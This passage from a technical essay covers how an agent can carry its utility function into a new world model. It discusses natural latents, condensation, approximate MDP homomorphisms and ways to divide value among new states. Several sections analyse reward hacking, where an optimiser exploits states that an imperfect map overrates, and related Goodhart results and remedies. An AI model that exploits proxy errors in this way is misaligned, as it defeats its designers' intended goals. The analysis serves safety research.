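The exact case has a short proof. Given any fixed value of the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, but they are also always equal. If each takes some value with probability p, then both take it with probability p² because they are independent, and with probability p because they are equal. So p² = p, and p must be 0 or 1. The redundant variable therefore has only one possible value once the mediator is fixed.

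The proof also shows how to compute g. To find g at a given value of the new latent, we apply f₁ to any X₁ that the new model allows for that value. Every allowed X₁ gives the same answer, so the ties that arose with the four identical rooms can't occur.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses determines it. The converse relies on Bob being free to choose his model. He could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because once we know X₁, it has no uncertainty left to share with X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this model, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since Wentworth and Lorell assume from the start that it mediates, it is natural. Under their assumptions, Alice can guarantee translation from every model Bob might have if and only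 if her latent is natural.

A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the assumption about Alice's latent is necessary. Without it, her latent could be a constant, which is a function of any variable but contains no information. However, the old variable doesn't have to mediate for values to carry over, because the proof needs only a redundant old variable and a new latent that mediates. For example, a goal about the bicycle's colour would translate even though two patches of the photograph also share the lighting, which the colour does not explain.

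If Alice's latent mediates, it determines every other redundant variable, so every goal guaranteed to translate is a function of it. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic, like temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell measure errors by entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a known outcome has none. The redundancy error for X₁ is the entropy that remains in the variable when we know X₁, and likewise for X₂. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when we know the mediator. The entropy of the redundant variable given the mediator is at most the sum of the three errors:

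H(redundant variable | mediator) ≤ ε_mediation + ε₁ + ε₂.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is the mediator, with no mediation error. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

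Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so for the roughly 6% of coins closest to fair, the second batch gives little information about which side came up more often in the first. Each of these coins contributes up to one bit of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell count an error of 0.058 bits for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The error for the first batch is actually zero, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits, a step they leave as an exercise. A normal approximation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.041 bits.

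If an agent's old goal was to own a coin that had landed heads more often than tails, it could therefore look for coins with a bias above one half. A small error in bits can still be harmful if the agent mostly meets coins that are nearly fair. The median translates well because it is nearly redundant, even though it is far from being a natural latent. It accounts for only about one of the nearly 4 bits of information that the two batches share.

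### When no natural latent exists

If a latent is exactly redundant, f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. If the latent also mediates, the observables are independent given the value of that constraint. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. For example, suppose two witnesses each write down the colour of the same traffic light and the result of a private coin flip. The colours they write down always match, and their notes are independent given the colour, so the colour is a natural latent.

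A single unreliable copy is enough to break the condition. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂ that is wrong 10% of the time. The table gives the probability of each pair of values.

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X₁ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose some variable is redundant here. X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, so f₁(0) must equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). X₁ = 1 can also occur with either value, so f₁(1) must equal them too, and the variable is a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between two bits that usually agree, so this distribution has no exact natural latent.

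Information theorists have three measures of what two variables share, and they give different answers for this pair:

- The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute from either observable alone. Here it is 0 bits.
- The mutual information is the amount that one observable reveals about the other, on average. Here it is 0.531 bits.
- The Wyner common information is the least information that a mediator can carry about the two observables. Here it is 0.873 bits.

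An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, and a little noise can make them differ. If X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁, all three are 1 bit. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information falls to zero.

When no natural latent exists, the Gács–Körner measure can also be used to identify the goals that have the exact guarantee. They are the functions of the largest redundant variable, because every redundant variable is a function of it. For the unreliable copy, only a constant utility qualifies, so the theory is useful mainly in its approximate form.

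Some approximation errors are unavoidable. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures redundancy error by how much one observable adds to what the other already reveals about the latent. The two redundancy errors then add up to

(information the latent carries about both observables) − (information the observables share) + (mediation error).

For the unreliable copy, a perfect mediator carries at least 0.873 bits, so the redundancy errors total at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

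The bias of a die has a similar problem. If Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls of the same length, adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. More rolls make the estimate more precise but don't bring the redundancy error below half a bit, although the error becomes small compared with the total information that the runs share. A coarser goal, such as having a die that favours six, does better because only dice near the boundary are in doubt. Programmers who want a goal to survive a change of model therefore have some reason to define it by broad categories instead of exact quantities.

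### Can the theorem carry an agent's values?

De Blanc's temperature regulator is a promising case. Suppose its new quantum model makes the same predictions as the old one for two separate parts of the region, and the new latents account for any correlation between those parts. The new latents then determine the temperature, to within the approximation errors, even if none of them refers to atoms.

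However, the theorem applies to a fixed probability distribution and doesn't include actions. If the regulator turns on a heater in one corner, the two parts of the region no longer have the same temperature, and the variable stops being redundant. The guarantee would have to hold for the distribution each available plan produces, which brings back much of the difficulty of finding a map that commutes with every action.

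Another obstacle is that the two models must agree on the observables. This is a weaker requirement than a homomorphism, because the models need to agree only about two chosen parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories, to the extent that the old theory predicted those parts correctly. But if the agent changed its theory because a prediction about those parts failed, the theorem no longer applies.

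Translation can also fail when two agents' predictions nearly agree. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. But the message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty and so cannot determine the message.

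Suppose the first agent's model is the old one, and the agent's goal is for the message to be a poem. In the new model, the message sent and the message received are different, and the goal could refer to either. As with the two readings of old cell 3, the programmers had no reason to distinguish them when working with the old model.

Wentworth and Lorell partly fix this by constructing each agent's latent through resampling, which means drawing a fresh value for each observable given the other. In the channel example, the two agents still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The general bound for this construction gets worse as the number of observables grows.

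Some commenters doubted that the original result was a flaw, because a little decisive evidence should sometimes overturn a person's concepts. That is a fair point about learning, but an agent whose concepts have changed this way still needs a goal.

The theorem also excludes new models whose latents don't mediate. For instance, a model might predict each batch of rolls directly from the previous batch and have no latent for the bias. An agent could still compute a redundant variable from such a model by applying f₁ to the model's X₁. But this works for every redundant variable, so programmers could have defined the goals that have the guarantee over the observables in the first place. The observables can be parts of the world, such as regions of gas, instead of the sensor readings that de Blanc wanted to avoid. The old and new models must then already share those parts, though, and identifying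 them is a smaller version of the original problem.

Finally, what people value need not be redundant. If the goal is for the 137th roll to be a six, the other rolls don't show whether the agent succeeded. Someone who hides their unhappiness may show little sign of it in any two separate observations. A commenter on the forum version called this the remaining challenge, because people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

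### Condensation and systems of many latents

A natural latent is a single variable over a chosen set of observables, but a world model usually has many latents, each relevant to different things. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory that compares whole systems of latents.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains condensation using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The clerks aim to organise the notebooks so that they fetch as little text as possible. The notebooks are the latents, and the answers are what Eisenstat calls the given variables. A system is a perfect condensation if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain.

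*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently from the two words on that topic ("cat" and "dog" for animals, "hammer" and "saw" for tools). Each word contains 2 bits of information, one of which is the topic. The table compares, in bits, three ways of storing the topic.

| Words asked about | Information in the answers | Each word filed separately | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only |
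|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system with a topic notebook for all three words is a perfect condensation, because in the others the clerk has to fetch the topic more than once.

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes Eisenstat's main results. In a perfect condensation, each given variable determines every latent that contributes to it, just as any of the three words reveals the topic. Besides this redundancy, the latents must satisfy certain independence conditions. The latent for any set of questions forms a group with all the latents above it, meaning those that also help with further questions. If two systems are perfect condensations of the same given variables, each such group in one system determines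 the corresponding group in the other.

The latents may not correspond one to one. In Kirchner's example, one agent's notebook for word 1 might distinguish "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while another agent's distinguishes "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both systems score perfectly, but neither notebook alone gives any information about the other. Each agent can work out the other's notebook only by combining its own with the topic. If a utility function depended on the first agent's notebook, g would therefore need two of the second agent's latents as inputs.

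Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement between condensations. A natural latent becomes a perfect condensation if one assigns it to all the observables and assigns each observable to itself. Condensation can also include latents that only some of the observables share, and details specific to one observable.

Perfect condensations do not always exist, and Demski notes that even a good approximation may be impossible. For example, suppose that an even number of three lamps is always on, and that the four possible states are equally likely. Any two lamps are independent, so only a constant can be computed from each of them alone. In a perfect condensation, each lamp would therefore need its own 1-bit notebook. Answering a question about all three lamps would require reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2, because any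 two lamps determine the third.

Eisenstat also proved a more general theorem for imperfect systems, with bounds that depend on how far the latents fall short of the ideal conditions. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), he explains that the theorem should give a one-to-one match between latents if both systems are nearly perfect and no two latents in a system contribute to almost the same set of given variables. Without this separation, a small set of latents in one system should still determine each latent in the other. That is good enough for translating utilities, because g can take several inputs. But Eisenstat wants less artificial examples than the current one, in which each observation combines rolls of several loaded dice. Kirchner scored features from small language models but had not tested whether two systems with good scores agree.

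Condensation still requires common ground. Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and Relevance* that both theories start from a few variables on which the agents already agree and argue that the agents will therefore agree on more abstract concepts. The given variables need not be observable, so programmers could include the quantity they value among them. But then the new model would already have to contain that quantity, so the programmers would be assuming the translation they were looking for.

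## What goes wrong when the map is only approximate?

Evidence against the old model usually rules out an exact map, so an agent that translates its utility function will generally need an approximate one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from rewards, have studied a similar problem, in which an agent plans in a small, simplified model and then acts in a large, detailed one. Several results give upper bounds on how much reward the agent can lose this way.

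### Limits on the loss

Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), derived one such limit from a 1978 result by Whitt. Here the detailed MDP corresponds to the new model, and the simplified one to the old model. As with their exact homomorphisms, the map may rename actions, and the agent reuses the simplified model's best policy in the detailed one. Three quantities determine how badly this can go:

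- Kr is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the reward in the detailed model and the reward for the translated state and action.
- Kp measures errors in the dynamics. For one state and action, take each simplified state and compare the detailed model's probability of entering its fibre with the simplified model's probability of entering the state itself. Kp is the largest sum of these differences for any state and action, and it lies between 0 and 2.
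- B is the range of the simplified rewards, from lowest to highest.

A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The loss is the best total the agent could have earned in the detailed model minus what the borrowed policy earns there. From any starting state, it is at most

2/(1 − γ) · [ Kr + γ/(1 − γ) · B · Kp/2 ].

The bracket limits the error from looking one step ahead. Kr limits the error in the immediate reward. The simplified model can misplace at most Kp/2 of the probability, and misplacing it can change the later total by at most B/(1 − γ). These errors build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The factor of 2 is needed because the simplified model's value estimates may be too high for the policy it produces and too low for the best one.

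If Kr is 0.01, Kp is 0.02 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the formula reduces to 0.02/(1 − γ)².

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total reward | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

The limit on the error grows with the square of the planning horizon, while the available reward grows only in proportion to the horizon. When the discount factor γ is above 0.98, the limit exceeds the total available reward, so it guarantees nothing. Ravindran and Barto note that without discounting, the error can be unbounded in some examples.

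In their definition, the simplified model's probabilities are averages over the states it merges, but the proof does not depend on how one averages, so it also applies to an old model that the programmers wrote by hand. They also point out that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two MDPs, so the existence of one is uninformative until someone calculates the errors.

The limit can also be far higher than the actual loss. In the five-cell corridor, suppose we map the middle cell to old cell 2 and every other cell to its natural counterpart. The two models then give completely different predictions for a step left from the middle, so Kp is 2, the worst possible value. With γ = 0.9, the formula allows a loss of 180 when the largest possible total is 10. But the agent loses nothing, because stepping right is the best policy in both corridors. A policy depends only on which action has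 the highest value, and large errors can leave that unchanged.

### A distance that takes account of consequences

Kp treats all misplaced probability alike, whether it lands in a similar state or in a disastrous one. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), replaced it with a distance based on how states behave. The distance between taking action a in state s and taking action b in state u is

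c₁ · |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + c₂ · (transport cost),

where R is the reward and the weights c₁ and c₂ add up to at most one. The transport cost is the optimal transport distance between the two distributions over next states, where moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. This makes the definition circular, but one can start with all distances at zero and repeat the calculation until the numbers settle. To compare two whole states, one pairs each action in either state with the most similar action in the other and takes the worst of these matches.

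Two states are at distance zero exactly when some MDP homomorphism merges them. If c₂ is at least γ, the best totals obtainable from two states differ by at most their distance divided by c₁. Taylor and colleagues used this to tighten Ravindran and Barto's limit on the loss. In the example with γ = 0.9, the simplified model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the wrong states, and Ravindran and Barto's formula allows for a difference of 10 between the totals of the right and wrong states. If those states are only c₁ apart, their totals differ by at most 1, and the limit on the loss falls from 2 to 0.38.

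The tighter formula uses the distances of the simplified model. For an agent in an ontological crisis, the simplified model is the old one, which already has a utility function. The agent could therefore calculate the distances, though this would take a lot of computation in a large model.

Taylor and colleagues tested their distance on a cross-shaped maze of 25 cells with a reward at the centre. As they loosened the tolerance for merging, the number of groups fell quickly and levelled off at six or seven. The natural grouping has seven: the centre and six sets of four cells equally far from it. Later work generalized the idea. According to *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025), merging states within ε of each other loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives distances that still limit differences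 in value when the agent aims to maximize total or average reward without discounting, where the older formulas diverge.

### Preserving values instead of dynamics

Majeed and Hutter (2018) showed in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* that merging states that behave differently can be nearly harmless if their actions have similar values. In one maze, they reversed the effects of "up" and "down" in a cell and adjusted the rewards to compensate. The cell no longer behaved like its mirror image, but the values of its actions did not change. They also warn that a crude enough map, such as one that sends every state to the same one, can leave an agent arbitrarily worse off.

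In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) let each simplified state stand for a probability distribution over detailed states, the same direction as de Blanc's φ⁻¹. V is the matrix whose rows are these distributions, and P and Q are the transition matrices of the detailed and simplified models under some policy, with a row for each current state. If QV = VP, and each simplified reward is the average of the detailed rewards under its distribution, then the value of each simplified state is exactly the average of the detailed values under that distribution. Such a Q exists if every transition distribution in the detailed model is a linear combination of the rows of V. For example, if every action leads to one of two distributions over next states, or to an even mixture of the two, then two simplified states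 are enough. Zhao and colleagues argue that an exact homomorphism would need at least three.

They also give a lower limit on performance when the condition fails, but one step of the proof assumes the condition holds exactly, and a small example contradicts the result. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 2, with a reward of −1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. If all three states are merged with equal weights, the error term in the limit is zero, so with γ = 0.9 the true total discounted reward should be at least the merged model's −3.33. From a random starting state, it is about −4.75.

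### The reward that the limits assume

All of these results measure loss against a reward defined on the detailed model. Kr compares the simplified rewards with it, Majeed and Hutter compare the values it produces, and Zhao and colleagues average it. This makes sense for simplifying a problem already stated in full, but an agent in an ontological crisis has no reward on the detailed model.

If diamond was worth 10 in the old model and corresponds to an even mixture of two isotopes in the new one, Zhao and colleagues' condition on rewards allows the isotopes to be worth 10 each, or 20 and 0, because both pairs average 10.

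Designers could fill the gap with the translated utility U∘φ. If φ sends each new state to a single old one, this makes Kr zero by construction. But the formula then bounds only the loss, measured by U∘φ itself, from reusing the agent's old plans. A useless translation can make this bound zero. If φ sends every new state to an old state that no action leaves, such as "permanently broken", Kp is zero as well. The zero bound is correct because the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

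If a correct reward on the new model existed, and U∘φ were within K of it in every state, an agent that planned perfectly for U∘φ would lose at most 2K/(1 − γ) in total correct reward. With K = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of a possible 100. But nobody can calculate K without the correct reward. The limits are still useful for comparing candidate maps, since a map with a lower Kp lets more of the agent's old plans carry over, but they cannot show that any candidate is good enough.

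### A small error that reverses a choice

Suppose the old model has three states, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1,000. The new model has a state s that should map to the old state worth 0, but the agent's map gives that state a probability of 0.998 and the state worth 1,000 a probability of 0.002. Another new state, r, maps correctly to the old state worth 1.

The error at s is −ln 0.998, or about 0.002, using the KL divergence with the true distribution as the first argument, as de Blanc did. That would be easy to overlook, since his best maps for the corridor had a total error of 6.88. But the translated utility of s is 0.998 × 0 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, so the agent will choose s, which is actually worth 0, over r, which is worth 1.

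The harm depends on the misplaced probability multiplied by the utility of the old state it lands on, but the divergence depends only on the probability. If the best old state were worth a million, a misplaced probability of 0.000002 would do the same damage, with a divergence of about 0.000002. Averaging over states hides the problem further. If s is one of 10,000 new states and the map is perfect for all the others, a divergence of 0.002 at s becomes an average of 0.0000002 per state.

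A search like de Blanc's won't necessarily remove such errors, because the quantity it minimises doesn't include utilities. His printed results contain an error of about this size. Translating the corridor's middle cell to the old model and back puts a probability of 0.001 on the goal cell. This was harmless because the goal had a utility of only 1.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

An agent that chose among the 10,000 states at random would almost never land in s. But an agent that maximises translated utility picks the state with the highest number, and a number can be high either because the state is good or because the map overrates it. The more options the agent can compare, the more likely a badly overrated state is to come out on top. Whether this does harm depends on what else is available. The error at s makes no difference if the agent can reach the state worth 1,000, but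 if the best it can really achieve is r, the error will lead it to choose s. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training with imperfect rewards. The obvious danger there is a bad output that scores above the best one, but a bad output with a middling score can also do harm, because training may stall near it.

In reinforcement learning, this failure is called reward hacking. An agent optimises a proxy for the true reward and does badly by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For a translated utility, the proxy is U∘φ and the true reward is whatever the programmers would want on the new model.

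One of their examples shows how merging states can cause a reversal. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but its proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy never reverses the true order of two plans, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen. A state map can cause the same reversal when it maps new states of unequal value to the same old state. It won't do so as long as the differences in value it ignores are small compared with those it keeps.

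Their main theorem rules out such luck when the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. A policy's total reward is the reward for each state-action pair times the expected number of visits to that pair, with later visits discounted, summed over all pairs. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function divides these points into parallel slices of equal value. If the slices of two reward functions are not parallel to each other, some small step from any point inside the set raises the value under one function and lowers it under the other. Two functions avoid every such reversal only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. This remains true if the agent considers only policies within some fixed margin of the best, however small the margin.

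Unless U∘φ is trivial or already ranks all the policies correctly, it will put some pair of them in the wrong order. The exception is finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that some proxy causes no reversals even though it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They concede that their definition is strict, and perhaps too strict, since it counts tiny reversals and reversals between policies that no agent would ever find. A hackable proxy will therefore not necessarily be hacked, though they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

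*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that last result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. It also extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong dynamics. Outside trivial cases, if the set of policies is rich enough, two models with the same states and rewards but different transition probabilities will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not avoid this problem in general. Since the new model will have errors of its own, even a perfect φ would not make the agent's rankings reliable.

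The same work shows how to keep the reversals small. Let δ be the largest probability that one model misplaces relative to the other, for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each way, provided that the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the agent would need a model about a hundred times more accurate.

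### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to cap the utilities. If the programmers cap the best old state at 10, state s is worth only 0.002 × 10 = 0.02, and the agent correctly chooses r. Rescaling the utilities to 0, 0.001 and 1 would also give them an upper limit, but s would then be worth 0.002 and would still beat r. The cap works because it brings the best state's utility closer to the others, which changes the agent's goal. Under the original utilities, the agent would give up the state worth 1 for any chance above 0.1% of reaching the best one. With the cap, it would need a chance above 10%. The agent still ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but it no longer ranks lotteries as the programmers intended.

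Another approach requires the map to be accurate in every state instead of on average. If φ misplaces at most ε of the probability for each new state, and the old utilities span a range B, every translated utility is within εB of the correct one. Any two states whose correct utilities differ by more than 2εB then keep their order. In the example, guaranteeing the order of two states whose utilities differ by 1 requires ε to be below 0.0005.

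Under this rule, a single bad state disqualifies a map, however good the map is elsewhere. Designers could instead measure each error by the utility at stake, as Taylor and colleagues' distance does through rewards. But then two agents with the same pair of models and different goals would need different maps, which violates de Blanc's requirement that φ depend only on the models' structure. Both versions also require knowing which old state s should have mapped to, which is no easier to find than the missing reward.

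In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) doubt that uniform limits on error are realistic, because many proxies are far from the true reward in some states. They assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as the agent's ordinary behaviour, tends to visit. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. They therefore penalise the agent for straying from those situations.

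How we measure a new policy's departure from the base policy matters a great deal. Suppose the translation overrates a worthless state, giving it utility t. The base policy reaches this state with probability 1/t², and a new policy reaches it with probability 2/t, which raises the average translated utility by about 2. The table compares the KL divergence of the new policy's outcomes from the base policy's with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability.

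| Translated utility t | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | 4 |

The more extreme the overrated state, the smaller the KL divergence for the same apparent gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. Bounded or light-tailed rewards prevent this. The reward models they tested, which score the output of language models, looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

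For the same gain, the χ² divergence is the same in both rows. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a large enough χ² penalty on the states and actions a policy visits guarantees a higher true reward than the base policy's. Penalising visited states worked better than penalising only the choice of actions in all their test environments, which included pandemic control and blood glucose regulation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* presents a related method that stops optimising before raising the proxy reward starts to lower the true reward.

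An agent that stays close to familiar behaviour loses much of the benefit of its new model. A diamond maximizer that has discovered nuclear physics might find a far better way to make diamond, but one that involves states its earlier behaviour would never have reached. The size of the penalty also depends on how well U∘φ correlates with the true reward, which someone has to estimate without access to that reward.

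The agent could also keep several candidate maps and choose the plan whose worst result under any of them is best. The results are on a common scale because every candidate translates the same U. If one map overrates s and another does not, the worst-case value of s is 0 and the agent chooses r. In the ring of four identical rooms, where averaging the four maps made all plans equally good, this agent would walk round the ring. That earns an average of 1/4 per step under every map, while alternating between two rooms earns nothing under two of them. However, the agent could have earned 1/2 per step by alternating between the right room and a neighbour.

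Methods for acting cautiously under uncertain rewards already exist. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes one that maximises the worst-case reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. For state maps, the difficulty is choosing which candidate maps to include. If they all share an error, caution gives no protection against it. If even one sends every new state to "no carbon", the worst case is zero for every plan, and the agent has no reason to do anything. Comparing plans by regret, the amount by which each falls short of the best plan under a given map, would solve this second problem, because every plan has zero regret under a map that gives them all the same value. But a map that swapped diamond with lead could still block every plan to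 make diamond, and the agent would need some reason outside the maps to exclude that one.

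## How should value be divided among new states that share an old one?

An undisputed map can still leave the agent's goal incomplete. If φ sends each new state to a single old one, the translated utility U∘φ is the same for all new states that share an old one (a fibre of φ), so the agent can tell these states apart but has no preference among them. If φ is also an exact homomorphism onto the old states, the highest total utility the agent can achieve is the same from every state in a fibre, so the new distinctions don't matter to it even as means to something else.

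An agent is sometimes right to be indifferent between new states that share an old one. For example, a diamond maximizer may have no reason to care how many neutrons its carbon contains. In other cases, this indifference means the agent loses part of its goal.

### A staircase of utilities

Suppose an agent's old model is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number, so the agent wants to reach the far end. Its new model describes the same line with 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious φ drops the last digit, so it maps 57 to 5 and 90 through 99 to 9. The translated utility rises by 1 at each multiple of ten and is constant in between. Because 90 and 99 have the same utility, the agent may stop at 90, nine positions short of the far end.

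An exact map does not prevent this. Suppose a push to the right moves the agent one position in the old model and ten in the new one, or fewer if it hits the wall. The sensor shows only the tens digit. Then φ is exact, and it is the only exact map because each old state has its own sensor reading. At position 90, one more push would take the agent to 99, but both positions map to the same old state, so the translated utility gives the agent no reason to push.

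If the agent instead moves one place at a time, the flat steps can stop it much earlier. At position 82, an agent that plans five moves ahead can move right only as far as 87, which has the same utility as 82, so it has no reason to move right.

### Choosing the likeliest utility function

One remedy is to infer the missing detail. The designers give the agent a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible utility functions on the new model. The agent then adopts the most probable function whose average over each fibre equals the old utility. The staircase meets this condition, and so do countless other functions, so the prior has to decide between them. It expresses the designers' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what a utility function should be like. Three candidates are:

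- Smoothness: if an action often takes the agent from one state to another, the two states should have similar utilities.
- Symmetry: if relabelling the states leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it should leave the utilities unchanged too.
- Simplicity: a short, fast program should be able to compute the utilities.

For the line, an obvious smooth choice is x/10, where x is the new position. Its average over positions 90 to 99 is 9.45, which is 0.45 too high, and it is too high by the same amount in every other fibre. The function x/10 − 0.45 therefore meets the condition. Subtracting a constant changes no preference, so the agent heads for position 99 with either function.

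However, "smooth" can mean several things. A prior that penalises changes of slope selects this straight line, whose slope is constant, while one that penalises the squared differences between neighbouring positions selects a curve that flattens towards the ends.

| Utility function | Position 89 | Position 90 | Position 94 | Position 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Straight line | 8.45 | 8.55 | 8.95 | 9.45 |
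| Flattened curve | 8.51 | 8.64 | 9.02 | 9.21 |

Both smooth functions give position 99 the highest value, but they order some gambles differently. Suppose the agent can have position 94 for certain or toss a coin between 90 and 99. The toss is worth more than position 94 under the straight line, where its expected value is 9.00, but less under the curve, where its expected value is 8.92.

Smoothing also works badly for goals whose utility changes abruptly. Suppose old position 9 had utility 1 and all the others had utility 0. A smooth function has to start rising before position 90, but its average over the 80s must still be zero, so it first has to fall below zero. Under the second prior, position 89 is worth 0.39, position 82 is worth −0.17 and position 70 is worth 0.04. The agent would prefer position 70 to position 82, although both had utility 0 under the old goal and 82 is closer to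 the target.

Another problem with the averaging condition is that it counts every new state equally. If carbon-13 diamond is worth nothing, carbon-12 diamond must be worth 20 for the two to average 10. If the weights instead match the isotopes' natural abundance, about 99% carbon-12 and 1% carbon-13, carbon-12 diamond only needs to be worth about 10.1. To set such weights, designers need to know how often each state occurs, which depends partly on what the agent does.

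### When a stochastic map is smooth already

De Blanc's maps can assign probabilities, which suggests a reply to the staircase example. If the probabilities change gradually from one new state to the next, the translated utilities do too. In de Blanc's five-cell corridor, for example, φ splits the new middle cell about equally between old cells 2 and 3. If the four old cells have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new cells have utilities of about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, with no ties.

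It works because the middle cell has no single old counterpart. On the line of 100 positions with a sensor that shows the tens digit, every new state has a single old counterpart, and the only exact map is the deterministic one that produces the staircase.

An inexact stochastic map could still give the agent the preferences of the straight line. It would divide each new position x between the two old positions on either side of x/11, so that the translated utility is x/11. Position 99 would map to old position 9. But position 90 would map to old position 8 with probability 0.82 and to 9 with probability 0.18, even though the sensor at 90 reads 9. The designers would then be using φ to express a preference rather than to describe how the two models correspond.

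Under a stochastic map, each new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the highest is 9 and positions 90 to 99 must average 9, then all ten must be worth exactly 9. The map can give them different values only if their average falls below 9.

### Isotopes and chimpanzees

A prior or a better map may not be enough, because in some cases there may be no right utilities for the agent to discover.

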